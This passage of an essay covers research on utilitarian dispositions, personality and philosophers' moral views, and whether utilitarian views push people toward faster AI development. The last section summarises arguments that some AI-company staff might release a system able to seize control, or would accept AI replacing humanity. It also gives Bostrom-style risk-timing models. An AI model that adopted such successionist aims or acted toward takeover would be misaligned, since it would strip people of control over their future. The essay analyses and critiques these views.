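| Share of a $100 bonus they would donate | 0.40 | 0.03 | not measured | not measured |
| Protecting the environment for future people | 0.14 | -0.21 | not measured | not measured |
| Need for cognition | 0.06 | -0.03 | -0.03 | -0.06 |

People who score high on impartial beneficence tend to feel sympathy for others and a bond with people everywhere. They also say they would give more to charity, although no real money was at stake. People who score high on instrumental harm tend to be somewhat more callous and less sympathetic, and they are less concerned about the environment future generations will inherit. So accepting harm for the greater good doesn't seem to go with more concern for people's overall welfare.

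The link with religion is weak but surprising, because earlier research found religious people less utilitarian. Kahane and colleagues point out that Christianity, like utilitarianism, asks people to love strangers and give up possessions. In their data, religious people were much less willing to reject traditional moral rules (-0.48), and older utilitarianism scales may have mainly measured that willingness.

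These correlations are modest. Psychopathy and instrumental harm share about 9% of their variation in the American sample, so most people who accept instrumental harm aren't notably callous. In the French sample, correcting for measurement noise raises the correlation between psychopathy and instrumental harm from 0.28 to about 0.39, and the one between impartial beneficence and empathic concern from 0.29 to about 0.42. The correlation between the two subscales stays weak after correction, rising only from 0.07 to 0.10. Carron and colleagues also suggest that more psychopathic people are less inclined to maximise others' well-being, but the correlation they found was only 0.01.

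Because the profiles differ so much, a total score can mislead. Consider Dana and Erik, who both average exactly 4 on the nine items:

| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Five impartial beneficence items | 27 points (average 5.4) | 13 points (average 2.6) |
| Four instrumental harm items | 9 points (average 2.25) | 23 points (average 5.75) |
| All nine items | 36 points (average 4.0) | 36 points (average 4.0) |

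Dana thinks people should give up a kidney for a stranger and should never torture an innocent person. Erik thinks the opposite on both questions. On the American figures, people with Dana's scores should average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in empathic concern, and people with Erik's about 0.7 below it. Any study that used only the total score to predict, say, charitable giving or views on AI policy would treat Dana and Erik as identical. In the American results, the total score correlated at just 0.03 with protecting the environment, because one subscale correlated positively with it and the other negatively.

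### Where the two halves don't come apart

The French participants were mostly women and averaged 22 years old, much like the usual research volunteers, so the study does little to show that the findings hold for other people. Results from other countries are less consistent. Carron and colleagues describe a Turkish validation among students in which the signs were reversed. Impartial beneficence was associated with more psychopathy and less empathic concern, and instrumental harm with less psychopathy and more empathic concern. Carron and colleagues suspect a cultural difference. Swapped labels on the two subscales could also reverse all four signs, so that possibility is worth checking.

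The two subscales may be strongly correlated in a Chinese version of the scale. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports reliabilities of 0.79 for impartial beneficence, 0.86 for instrumental harm and 0.89 for all nine items together. Combining two unrelated sets of items normally lowers reliability, as it did in France, where the figures were 0.67 and 0.73 for the subscales and 0.64 for the whole scale. If all items vary about equally, the Chinese figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the subscales. The same calculation gives 0.07 for France, which matches the correlation the French researchers found.

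Chinese respondents may see the ideas in the two subscales as one outlook. Alternatively, they may tend to agree with any statement, which would raise their scores on both subscales because agreement counts as utilitarian on all nine items.

The two halves of the scale were also closely correlated (0.75) when Kahane and colleagues gave it to 81 people working in moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students. Those who called themselves more utilitarian scored higher on both halves. This makes sense because accepting utilitarianism commits a person to both, while people who reject it often hold a rival theory that limits both.

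The way the researchers recruited the philosophers probably inflated the correlation. They deliberately approached groups that lean towards utilitarianism, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and groups that lean against it, such as a conservative Catholic bioethics centre. As with the skeptical and concerned forecasters, choosing people from opposite ends of a debate makes correlations look larger. Still, recruitment alone is unlikely to raise a correlation from 0.14 to 0.75.

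Philosophical training might teach people to hold the two views together, or people who already hold both might be more likely to study moral philosophy. The correlation was about as strong among graduate students (0.74) as among more senior philosophers (0.78), so if training is responsible, it takes effect early. Many effective altruists and alignment researchers have read utilitarian philosophy without being philosophers, so their scores on the two subscales may also be more closely related than the public's, though this is an inference. It would be risky to assume that the public's profiles apply to them, particularly the link between accepting instrumental harm and low empathy.

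### Separating concern for outcomes from indifference to harm

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) defended the older research in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, partly on the basis of definitions. They call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. Choosing to push someone off a footbridge to save more lives therefore counts as utilitarian, even if the person making that choice has no interest in donating a kidney. The rest of their defence is empirical and depends on a method called process dissociation.

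Conway and Gawronski (2013) introduced process dissociation to moral psychology in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*. In this research, a deontological inclination is a tendency to reject harmful acts whatever their results. In an ordinary dilemma, a person may accept harm because they care a lot about the outcome or because they have little aversion to harm. Process dissociation separates these two reasons by presenting each dilemma in two versions.

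*Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes one such pair. Townspeople are hiding from soldiers, and a baby is about to cry and give them away. In the first version the soldiers will murder everyone, so smothering the baby saves lives, whereas in the second they will only force the townspeople into hard labour, so killing the baby does more harm than good. Someone who cares about outcomes should accept killing the baby only in the first version. Someone who objects to killing under any circumstances will refuse in both, and someone who is indifferent to both harm and outcomes may accept in both.

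The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. When outcomes don't decide the matter, the person rejects the harm with probability D and otherwise accepts it. If the harm does no overall good, concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both lead to rejection, so the chance of rejecting it is U + (1 − U) × D. If the harm serves the greater good, only aversion leads to rejection, so the chance is (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves U, which gives the two formulas:

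U = share of harms rejected when they do no overall good − share rejected when they serve the greater good

D = share rejected when they serve the greater good / (1 − U)

Suppose Farah and Gus each answer ten dilemmas in both versions.

| | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects harm that does no overall good | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Rejects harm that serves the greater good | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Utilitarian" answers on the usual scoring | 60% | 70% |
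| Concern for outcomes (U) | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Aversion to harm (D) | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.38 |

The usual scoring uses only the second row, and by that measure Gus is more utilitarian than Farah. But he cares less than Farah about outcomes and much less about harm. About half the time, he would kill the baby to spare the town some hard labour.

Using the usual scoring, Conway and colleagues reproduced many of the 2015 findings, including the apparent link between antisocial traits and utilitarian judgment. When they used process dissociation, antisocial traits predicted weaker deontological inclinations but not stronger utilitarian ones. Ordinary people's willingness to sacrifice one person also partly reflected a moral concern to minimise harm. Philosophers who called themselves utilitarians or consequentialists (consequentialism is the broader view that results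 determine what is right) were especially likely to endorse the sacrifices.

This solves, in outline, the puzzle that Bartels and Pizarro raised. Callous people choose the utilitarian answer more often because they lack one of the usual reasons for refusing it, while others choose it because they care about the people it would save. The Oxford researchers' data partly support this. In their sample of 282, willingness to endorse sacrifice had a correlation of 0.21 with impartial beneficence and 0.32 with instrumental harm, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The link with impartial beneficence puzzled Kahane and colleagues, who hadn't found it in their earlier work. They wondered whether it arose because the new dilemmas asked what a third person should do instead of what "you" should do.

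The reply doesn't undo the distinction between the two halves. Someone with a high U would rather lose one stranger than five, but wouldn't necessarily treat a stranger's child like their own or give away money they don't need, which is what Kahane and colleagues mean by impartial concern. The disagreement is therefore partly about which of these should be called "utilitarian". On the factual question, though, Conway and colleagues give a good reason not to treat approval of a sacrifice as a sign of callousness. The instrumental harm subscale has the same ambiguity as the old dilemmas, because all of its items describe harm that serves a greater good.

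Process dissociation has limits too. Conway et al. (2024) state in *Is it fair to kill one to save five?* that U and D describe patterns of answers, not philosophical commitments or mental processes. In the standard dilemmas, rejecting harm also means doing nothing, so a person who just prefers not to get involved will get a high D. Still, experiments suggest that U and D measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U.

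### Curious consequentialists and polite deontologists

Psychopathy and empathy are fairly narrow traits. In *Personality and moral judgment: Curious consequentialists and polite deontologists*, Smillie, Katic and Laham (2020) looked for links between moral judgment and the broader Big Five traits. They used a 100-item questionnaire that splits each trait into two aspects. Openness divides into intellect, which is curiosity about ideas and problems, and openness in a narrower sense. Agreeableness divides into compassion and politeness, and politeness covers respect for rules, authority and good manners.

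In the first study, 562 adults considered 14 questionable acts, such as lying, breaking a promise and killing. For each, they said whether the act is never permissible, permissible if it does more good than bad, or obligatory if it does more good than bad. More polite people gave fewer consequentialist answers, with a standardised coefficient of -0.24 when all ten personality aspects were in the model. More intellectually curious people gave more (0.17). Each aspect by itself accounted for only 2 or 3% of the variation in answers.

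The second study used process dissociation with 254 Australian students. Intellect predicted only concern for outcomes (0.35), and politeness predicted only aversion to harm (0.26), again with the other aspects held constant. Neuroticism predicted neither, although one influential theory holds that people reject sacrifices because of an automatic emotional reaction.

Under that theory, compassionate people should also reject harm, and they did, with a correlation of 0.24, almost as high as the 0.26 for politeness. But compassion's coefficient fell to 0.04 once politeness and the other aspects were in the model. Smillie and colleagues take this as a sign that respect for rules matters more than sympathy. They may be right, but compassion and politeness overlap so much that a small difference between them can determine which one appears to matter. In a model with only those two aspects, compassion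 narrowly missed the study's unusually strict significance threshold.

The result for intellect seems to conflict with findings from the Oxford scale, where need for cognition, a similar trait, had no link with either subscale in the American or French samples. The students' answers suggest why. Before any adjustment, intellect correlated at 0.22 with concern for outcomes and at 0.16 with aversion to harm. These tendencies mostly cancel out in a dilemma that sets them against each other, and intellect correlated at only 0.02 with accepting the sacrifice. The instrumental harm items also set them against each other, so they could easily fail to detect a curious person's interest in consequences.

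Effective altruists scored very high on need for cognition in the 2018 EA Survey. If Smillie and colleagues' results apply to them, they should pay unusual attention to consequences, but the results give little reason to expect them to be unusually willing to do harm.

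## Do philosophers' personalities predict their ethical views, and would that discredit the views?

Smillie and colleagues mostly studied people who had never had to defend a moral theory, as professional philosophers do for a living. Philosophy is a good place to look for effects of temperament on expert opinion, because philosophers know the opposing arguments well and still disagree, and no experiment is likely to settle their disagreements.

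### A survey of 314 philosophers

Yaden and Anderson used the PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers launched in 2009 to find out what other philosophers believe. Its 30 questions cover topics from free will to the nature of time. One asks respondents to choose between consequentialism, deontology (some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results) and virtue ethics (which starts from what a person of good character would do). Respondents can accept an answer, lean towards it or choose "other". Yaden and Anderson scored each possible answer as a separate view, which gave them 70 views.

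The survey went by email to 3,683 people, mostly in highly ranked philosophy departments, and others found it through a blog and social media. Of the 589 who began, 314 finished, passed an attention check and worked or studied in academic philosophy. Most of these were professors (264), 78% were men and 84% were left of centre. Participants answered the philosophical questions first, then a long set of psychological ones that included two items for each Big Five trait.

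With 70 views to compare against each trait, three or four correlations per trait should reach the usual significance threshold by chance. Yaden and Anderson therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. A correlation counted as significant only if its original p-value was below 0.05/70, or about 0.0007.

No correlation between a Big Five trait and a philosophical view was significant after the correction. Age, gender and income didn't predict any view either. The researchers had registered some predictions in advance, which they tested without the correction. They expected conscientious and agreeable philosophers to lean towards "anti-naturalism", a cluster of views that includes belief in God and in a non-physical mind. The correlations were 0.06 and 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Agreeable philosophers were slightly more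 likely to believe in God (0.12), but this result would not have been significant after the correction. Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?* listed it alongside results that were, so readers could easily think it equally solid.

Other characteristics did predict ethical views:

| Characteristic | Ethical view | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in numbers | Consequentialism | 0.22 |
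| | Virtue ethics | -0.25 |
| Having had a religious experience | Virtue ethics | 0.22 |
| | Consequentialism | -0.21 |
| | Moral realism (some moral claims are objectively true) | 0.21 |
| Use of psychedelics | Moral realism | -0.21 |
| Working in the analytic tradition | Diverting a trolley to kill one person instead of five | 0.23 |

Yaden and Anderson had predicted the link between numbers and consequentialism, because utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have described ethics as a kind of calculation. Liking numbers was more strongly linked to consequentialism than being good with them. The interest scale, which asks, for example, how helpful people find the tables and graphs in a newspaper story, had a modest correlation of 0.22 with consequentialism. The correlation was only 0.07 for people's ratings of their own mathematical ability, and the same for their scores on a short test of careful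 reasoning.

It is doubtful whether an interest in numbers counts as temperament. People could pick it up from their education, or from consequentialism itself. In a comment on Daily Nous, Gene Witmer pointed out that someone who thinks consequences determine what is right has a reason to care about measuring them. Similarly, people who already believe in God may be readier to describe an unusual experience as religious.

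### How much the survey could have missed

The Bonferroni correction protects against flukes but makes real links harder to find. With 314 people and a threshold of 0.0007, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to count. The chance of detecting a link depends on how strong it would look in an unlimited sample:

| Correlation in an unlimited sample | Chance that this survey would detect it |
|---|---|
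| 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.15 | 24% |
| 0.20 | 58% |
| 0.24 | 82% |

The survey could therefore reliably detect only correlations of about 0.24 or more. Because the short personality scales are noisy, the true correlations would have to be even larger. If the reliabilities are again 0.5 and 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.24 means a true one of about 0.38, and few links between personality and opinion are that strong. Yaden and Anderson acknowledge that their threshold may have been too strict, and they also published the uncorrected results.

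The scale may also have missed politeness, the half of agreeableness that Smillie and colleagues linked to fewer consequentialist answers. Its agreeableness items include being "generally trusting", and a philosopher can be trusting without much respect for rules.

Respondents gave their philosophical views before they described their personalities, so some may have described themselves in ways that matched their views. That should have made a link between personality and views easier to find, but none appeared.

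The survey makes it unlikely that any Big Five trait, as these short scales measure it, strongly predicts what philosophers believe. It can't rule out many weak links, which research on other groups would lead us to expect. Yaden and Anderson also suggest that some philosophers may have reported the positions they defend professionally rather than the ones they privately find convincing. Temperament might influence private convictions more.

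### Intuitions about cases

Most studies that did find links with personality measured judgments about particular cases rather than general positions. Participants read a short story and gave a verdict, such as whether a character acted freely. Philosophers call such verdicts intuitions. A considered view, such as consequentialism, is a general position that a philosopher may have reached by weighing many intuitions against arguments and other beliefs.

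The best-known example is free will. Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. In a typical experiment, participants read about someone in a world where every event is determined by earlier causes, then rate whether that person acted freely and is morally responsible. Extraverts tend to give more compatibilist ratings. *The Philosophical Personality Argument* (Feltz and Cokely, 2012) uses this finding as central evidence against relying on intuitions. Feltz and Cokely later combined the available studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2, though some attempts to reproduce the result had failed.

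Experts might have learned to resist the influence of personality. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) tested this idea in Germany by giving participants a ten-question quiz about the free will debate. Extraversion, especially its warmth component, predicted compatibilist answers even after they adjusted for quiz scores, and it accounted for about 5% of the variation. But the average score seems to have been only 1.5 out of 10, so few of the participants can have known the debate well. The study shows that a little knowledge doesn't remove the link, but leaves open whether expertise does.

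Holtzman (2013) asked people with doctorates in philosophy nine questions, seven of which got enough answers to analyse. Personality predicted the answers to three, including the trolley problem (neuroticism) and a puzzle about whether a person who is right by luck really knows something (neuroticism and openness). Holtzman took this as evidence that philosophy is intrinsically subjective. Three results are weak evidence for that claim, since one or two of the 35 comparisons between traits and questions should come out significant by chance.

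A larger study doesn't support the result for the trolley problem. In *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, Byrd (2022) surveyed 594 people in 2014 and 705 in 2019. Just over half of the first sample and about 40% of the second had a doctorate in philosophy or were working towards one. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, had almost no relation to whether people would divert the trolley (coefficients of 0.05 and -0.01, with a margin of error of about ±0.08). Extraverts were very slightly more willing to divert it in both surveys (0.09 and 0.08).

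The 2014 survey also included a question on whether free will is compatible with determinism. Extraversion had a coefficient of -0.03, so the survey didn't show the link found in the experiments. This may be because Byrd asked for people's general position, while Feltz and Cokely's participants judged a particular character in a story.

Byrd was mainly interested in reflection, the habit of checking a first impulse before answering. In a well-known test problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who got more of these problems right were more willing to divert the trolley, with correlations of 0.14 and up to 0.19 in the two surveys, but they were no more likely to be consequentialists. The link with diverting the trolley disappeared once Byrd adjusted for philosophical training,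 personality, open-minded thinking and other factors.

A characteristic can predict someone's verdict on a case without predicting the theory that the verdict is supposed to support, partly because the verdict and the theory are only weakly correlated. In Byrd's surveys, willingness to divert the trolley correlated with consequentialism at 0.25 in 2014 and 0.10 in 2019. If a trait correlates at 0.20 with the trolley verdict and affects people's moral theory only through that verdict, its correlation with consequentialism should be 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05, using the higher figure. A study would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, even without correcting for multiple tests. Both findings could therefore be right, with personality having some influence on intuitions and almost none of that influence being detectable in considered views.

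Byrd doesn't report how personality relates to consequentialism, because the full analysis covered only views clearly linked to reflection. Kahane and colleagues gave moral philosophers the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to check that it tracked their theories, not to test whether personality explained them.

Temperament could also influence philosophers' views indirectly, by affecting how much they trust intuitions. Andow tested this in *How do philosophers and nonphilosophers think about philosophy?* and found no important link between personality and attitudes to intuitions. Andow also describes what may be the earliest study of personality and philosophical views. In 1944, Hans Eysenck and a colleague recruited readers of the journal *Philosophy* and found no difference in temperament between idealists and materialists. That result is weak evidence because Eysenck probably fabricated data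 in other work.

### From influence to doubt

Suppose that better studies did find a link. Many people's first reaction would be that the views are then suspect, and Feltz and Cokely have turned a version of this reaction into an explicit argument:

1. Philosophers use some intuitions as evidence for philosophical claims.
2. Some differences in those intuitions go with differences in personality.
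3. If philosophers use intuitions as evidence and those intuitions vary with personality, then which claims a person endorses depends partly on that person's personality.
4. So which claims a person endorses depends partly on personality.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. "Partly" could mean a correlation of 0.05, and nothing in the argument says that the claims are false or that anyone should doubt them. To get to doubt, a critic needs something more like this:

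1. My temperament influenced my belief.
2. My temperament has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.
3. When something unrelated to the truth has influenced a belief, its holder should be less confident in it.
4. So I should be less confident.

The studies described so far found correlations at a single point in time, so they don't establish that temperament influenced anything. Andow notes that the reverse is also possible, since holding certain opinions might shape a personality. Even if extraversion does make people more likely to be compatibilists, a particular extravert may have become one because of a good book.

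Temperament seems obviously irrelevant to the truth about some questions, such as whether free will is compatible with determinism. Nobody would cite their own extraversion as evidence for compatibilism. Its irrelevance is less clear in ethics. On some theories, such as the one the philosopher Jesse Prinz defends, an act is wrong if people have a lasting disposition to disapprove of it. Temperament affects what people disapprove of, so on that theory it would help to make some moral claims true. Someone who thinks moral truths don't depend on anyone's feelings can't defend temperament's influence on their views this way.

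The main problem is the claim that any influence unrelated to the truth should lower confidence. Suppose Lena believes that the Earth is more than four billion years old because her parents happened to move to a town with a good school. Had they stayed where they were, she would think it was six thousand years old. Her parents' choice of town has nothing to do with the age of the Earth, but she has no reason to doubt her belief, because the move gave her access to good evidence.

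The philosopher Roger White examined the accusation "you just believe that because..." in a 2010 paper. As Yaden and Anderson summarise his argument, identifying what causes a belief doesn't necessarily bear on whether we should hold it. The causal story counts against the belief only if it gives some reason to think the belief is badly supported.

Katia Vavova's 2018 paper *Irrelevant Influences* proposes a principle for telling when an influence on people's beliefs discredits those beliefs. People should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the reasoning under suspicion. A consequentialist, for example, can't show that a love of numbers leads to moral truth by pointing out that it leads to consequentialism, because that assumes consequentialism is true.

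Under Vavova's principle, people should doubt a belief when they have reason to think they are mistaken, but they don't have to prove that they are reliable. If people had to set aside all their moral beliefs and then show that their moral judgment works, nobody could do it, because they would have nothing left to check it against. The same demand would undermine trust in memory and eyesight. So on Vavova's account, the mere possibility that temperament has led someone astray isn't enough reason for doubt. Some readers will find this too lenient, because it seems complacent to hold a belief exactly as before when the reliability of the process behind it is completely unknown, even without positive evidence of error.

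Disagreement can supply the missing reason for doubt. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, noticed that people who had studied there mostly accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that people who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected. He had no reason to think Oxford had better arguments, and he suspected he would have believed the opposite if he had gone to Harvard. The disagreement is worrying because equally able people, with access to the same arguments, reached opposite conclusions. Learning that the university caused the split matters mainly because it rules out the comforting explanation that the other side hadn't thought hard enough.

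### Three replies

One reply to the argument is that a trait may help a person notice reasons, much as good eyesight helps someone see a hawk that is there whether or not anyone sees it. Someone who likes numbers, for example, may take in the difference between 5,000 deaths and 5 million, which other people register only vaguely. That would be an advantage in ethics, but an interest in numbers could equally be a handicap if it draws attention away from promises, loyalties and other things that are hard to count. Yaden and Anderson accept that a link with a trait might undermine a view, vindicate it or be irrelevant to it. Their example is depression, which correlated at 0.21 with denying free will. Depression may distort a philosopher's judgment, but it may also involve experiences that seem to count as evidence against free will.

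This reply shows that the argument is incomplete without showing that it fails. Defenders of consequentialism who say that numerate people have better moral judgment need evidence that doesn't already assume consequentialism, such as evidence that people who like numbers make fewer plain mistakes when comparing large harms. Critics who say that focusing on numbers makes people overlook other considerations likewise need evidence that doesn't assume consequentialism is false.

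Another reply is that where a belief came from doesn't affect whether the argument for it works. Philosophers with different temperaments can check the same proof step by step. According to an essay in The Philosopher, the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch called philosophy an exploration of temperament. But she also told the BBC that philosophy isn't self-expression, because we can ask "is the conclusion true and is the argument valid?"

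That is right about an argument's steps, but an argument also needs premises, and in ethics these often rest on intuitions about cases, such as the intuition that it is wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge. A critic who doesn't share the intuition has nothing to check. Feltz and Cokely think personality influences these intuitions. Many arguments are also not proofs, so someone has to judge how strong they are, and temperament could affect that judgment too. The reply therefore works well only for the parts of a dispute that people can verify.

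The argument also doesn't apply to every philosophical use of intuitions. *Predicting Philosophical Disagreement* (2013) distinguishes projects that personality differences would make impossible from projects that only have to take account of them. An intuition that varies with extraversion is poor evidence about whether people really have free will, since extraverts and introverts can't both be right. But if the aim is to describe what people mean by "free", the two groups may mean different things, and the variation is part of the answer.

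The last reply is that the finding applies to every side, so nobody can use it against their opponents' views without also calling their own into question. If liking numbers helps explain why some people are consequentialists, disliking them helps explain why others aren't. Opinions on whether such findings matter also vary with philosophical outlook. About 68% of Yaden and Anderson's respondents thought the findings could have philosophical value, and naturalists, who want philosophy to stay close to science, were more likely to think so (0.20).

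If the trait distorts judgment in both directions, both sides should move towards the middle. As a rough calculation, suppose Hana is 70% confident in consequentialism and likes numbers one standard deviation more than the average philosopher. Assume that the correlation of 0.22 is entirely causal and entirely a distortion, and that philosophers' confidence has a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, which is a guess. The trait then accounts for 0.22 × 1.5, or 0.33 log-odds, of her confidence. Removing that lowers her confidence from 70% to about 63%. Ivo, who is 30% confident and likes numbers one standard deviation less than average, should go up to about 37%.

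Neither of them changes sides, even on the least favourable assumptions the data allow. The calculation also assumes that an average interest in numbers doesn't distort a philosopher's views. That may be wrong, since philosophers as a group could like numbers too much or too little, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal this.

### When the argument works

The argument is strongest when an experiment shows that the influence is real and that the resulting judgments can't all be right. Experiments on question order meet both conditions, but no personality study does. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), whose work Andow cites, gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgments, including those of ethics specialists, about as much as it changed other people's. Because the researchers controlled the order, it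 must have caused the difference. If the same dilemma gets one verdict when it comes first and another when it comes second, some of those verdicts are wrong whichever moral theory is true, which gives the independent reason for doubt that Vavova asks for.

How much else supports the belief also matters. A philosopher whose only ground for a principle is a feeling about one case should worry if the feeling depends on the order of the questions, but one who has several unrelated arguments for the principle can drop the case and lose little. Feedback also helps, because people who regularly find out whether they were right have a chance to correct for their own leanings. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are vulnerable to bias because they have little independent support and forecasters get little feedback on them. But we lack evidence that a particular trait causes high or low forecasts, and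 that it does so by distorting judgment.

Callousness comes closer than any Big Five trait to meeting the conditions. Callous people seem more willing to sacrifice one person to save five because they lack one of the usual reasons to refuse. On most moral theories, including utilitarianism, the victim's suffering matters, and a person who doesn't register it is missing a relevant fact. A callous person's judgment that the sacrifice is right is therefore weak evidence that it is. This objection doesn't apply to people who approve of the same sacrifice because they want to minimise harm.

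## Do utilitarian views lead people to favour faster AI development?

A person who would sacrifice one life to save five might also gamble with everyone's life if the benefit were large enough. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, thinks some people at AI companies would take that gamble. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he calls utilitarianism's influence on AI development an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government may eventually need to block it.

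Hendrycks is writing about total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being across all sentient beings. His argument has five steps:

1. Total utilitarians count every being's well-being equally, whatever its species.
2. AIs may become sentient, and their well-being would then count too.
3. AIs might get far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, and there could be vastly more of them.
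4. The largest total would then come from giving AIs nearly everything, even at humans' expense.
5. Few utilitarians would set out to end humanity, but nobody can control the outcome precisely. Faced with a choice between guaranteed human survival and a chance of a cosmos full of blissful AIs, some would risk extinction.

For example, the public might vote to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. An employee who thought AIs would govern better might then release a system capable of taking control.

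Hendrycks also points to a paper by Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman on "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently. It describes a compromise in which such minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. Hendrycks thinks this shows that utilitarians would choose the digital minds over humans if they couldn't have both. But if well-being rises in proportion to resources, utilitarians would give up only 0.01% of the total to keep humans alive. They should accept that loss for even a hundredth of a percentage point more chance of a good outcome. Sharing could improve the odds by at least that much, because people who expect to keep something have less reason to fight.

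### What AI company staff believe

Hendrycks's only figures on how common these views are come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 10% of people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AIs to be morally better than us, and about 5% because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates for the whole profession, not for the staff of the leading companies in particular. Hendrycks counts the 10% as utilitarians, but someone could think AIs will be wiser or more honest than people without caring about total pleasure.

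Most of Hendrycks's other evidence about staff concerns social ties. In the AI Frontiers essay, he lists marriages and a shared house that connect people at Anthropic with founders of effective altruism, and says that effective altruists lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such ties may affect whom companies hire, but they don't show what anyone thinks about extinction. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of these people would endorse that outcome. He also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single person, not with democracy.

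Some people in the field have openly welcomed AI replacing humanity. The computer scientist Rich Sutton said that if humans were holding the universe back, their extinction would be acceptable. Hendrycks classes Sutton as an accelerationist, someone who values intelligence and complexity more than well-being. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. He also named other motives for the race, including money and the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway. A utilitarian at a fast-moving company may be there for those reasons.

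### Replies to Hendrycks

Effective altruists discussed the essay in a forum thread, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One commenter objected that the essay makes them sound happy to see humans replaced, even though the movement worries about extinction almost obsessively. The commenter added that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AIs might feel nothing, suffer, or fail to build a flourishing future.

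Another reply, more relevant to the speed of development, is that anyone who wants a cosmos of blissful AIs has to solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of well-being. Someone objected that a misaligned AI might look after its own well-being while wiping out humans. It might, but a utilitarian who counted on that would be relying on luck, and more time for alignment research should make a good outcome more likely.

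Commenters also questioned Hendrycks's main reason for rejecting impartiality, which is that most people find its conclusions appalling, since slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too. Hendrycks prefers "Eigenism", a theory that people should give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected to. According to one commenter, a table in the paper on Eigenism implies that the family dog matters about 75% as much as all strangers from different cultures combined. This is a problem for Eigenism, but it doesn't affect Hendrycks's warning about what utilitarians might do.

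Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, criticises the usual name for the view that AI should replace humanity. Torres, a longtime critic of such views, says many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but still want biological humans to give way to "posthumans", such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. If so, a survey that asked only about replacement by AI would miss them.

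### If every future life counts

The best-known utilitarian argument about delay, from Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", favours caution, although its first step seems to favour speed. The local supercluster of galaxies has roughly ten trillion stars, and each might support ten billion people. Every second's delay in settling it therefore loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future lasts L years and each year is worth the same. A delay of T years then costs T/L of the total value, and lowering existential risk by an amount Δp gains Δp of it. The delay is worthwhile when

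T < Δp × L

If L is a billion years and Δp is one percentage point, any delay shorter than ten million years is worthwhile. Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians of this kind, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this line in its discussion of whether people who care most about the long-term future should work on anything else.

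Hendrycks himself made a similar argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote. The paper considers the objection that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay, and answers that humanity could lose the cosmos by going extinct. It recommends developing AI slowly enough to reduce existential risk to a negligible level, such as 0.001% per century. His 2026 essay doesn't contradict this, because it concerns people who think AIs could fill the cosmos after humans are gone.

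Bostrom's 2003 argument supports whatever lowers existential risk, whether or not that is a pause. By the formula, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in 100 million, and harmful if it raises the risk at all. In his later work on timing, Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to military programmes or less careful countries, or computer hardware might keep improving so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which could curtail humanity's potential forever. Two people who count all future lives equally can therefore disagree about a pause purely because they expect it to have different effects.

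Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from launching AI. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### If only people alive today count

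Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery showed that faster AI development can be the better choice if only existing people matter. Even if a successful AI launch gave people with 40 years left only 1,000 years instead of 1,400, they should prefer it to no launch as long as the risk of dying from it was below 96%.

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's timing model includes it. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best delay is

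t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

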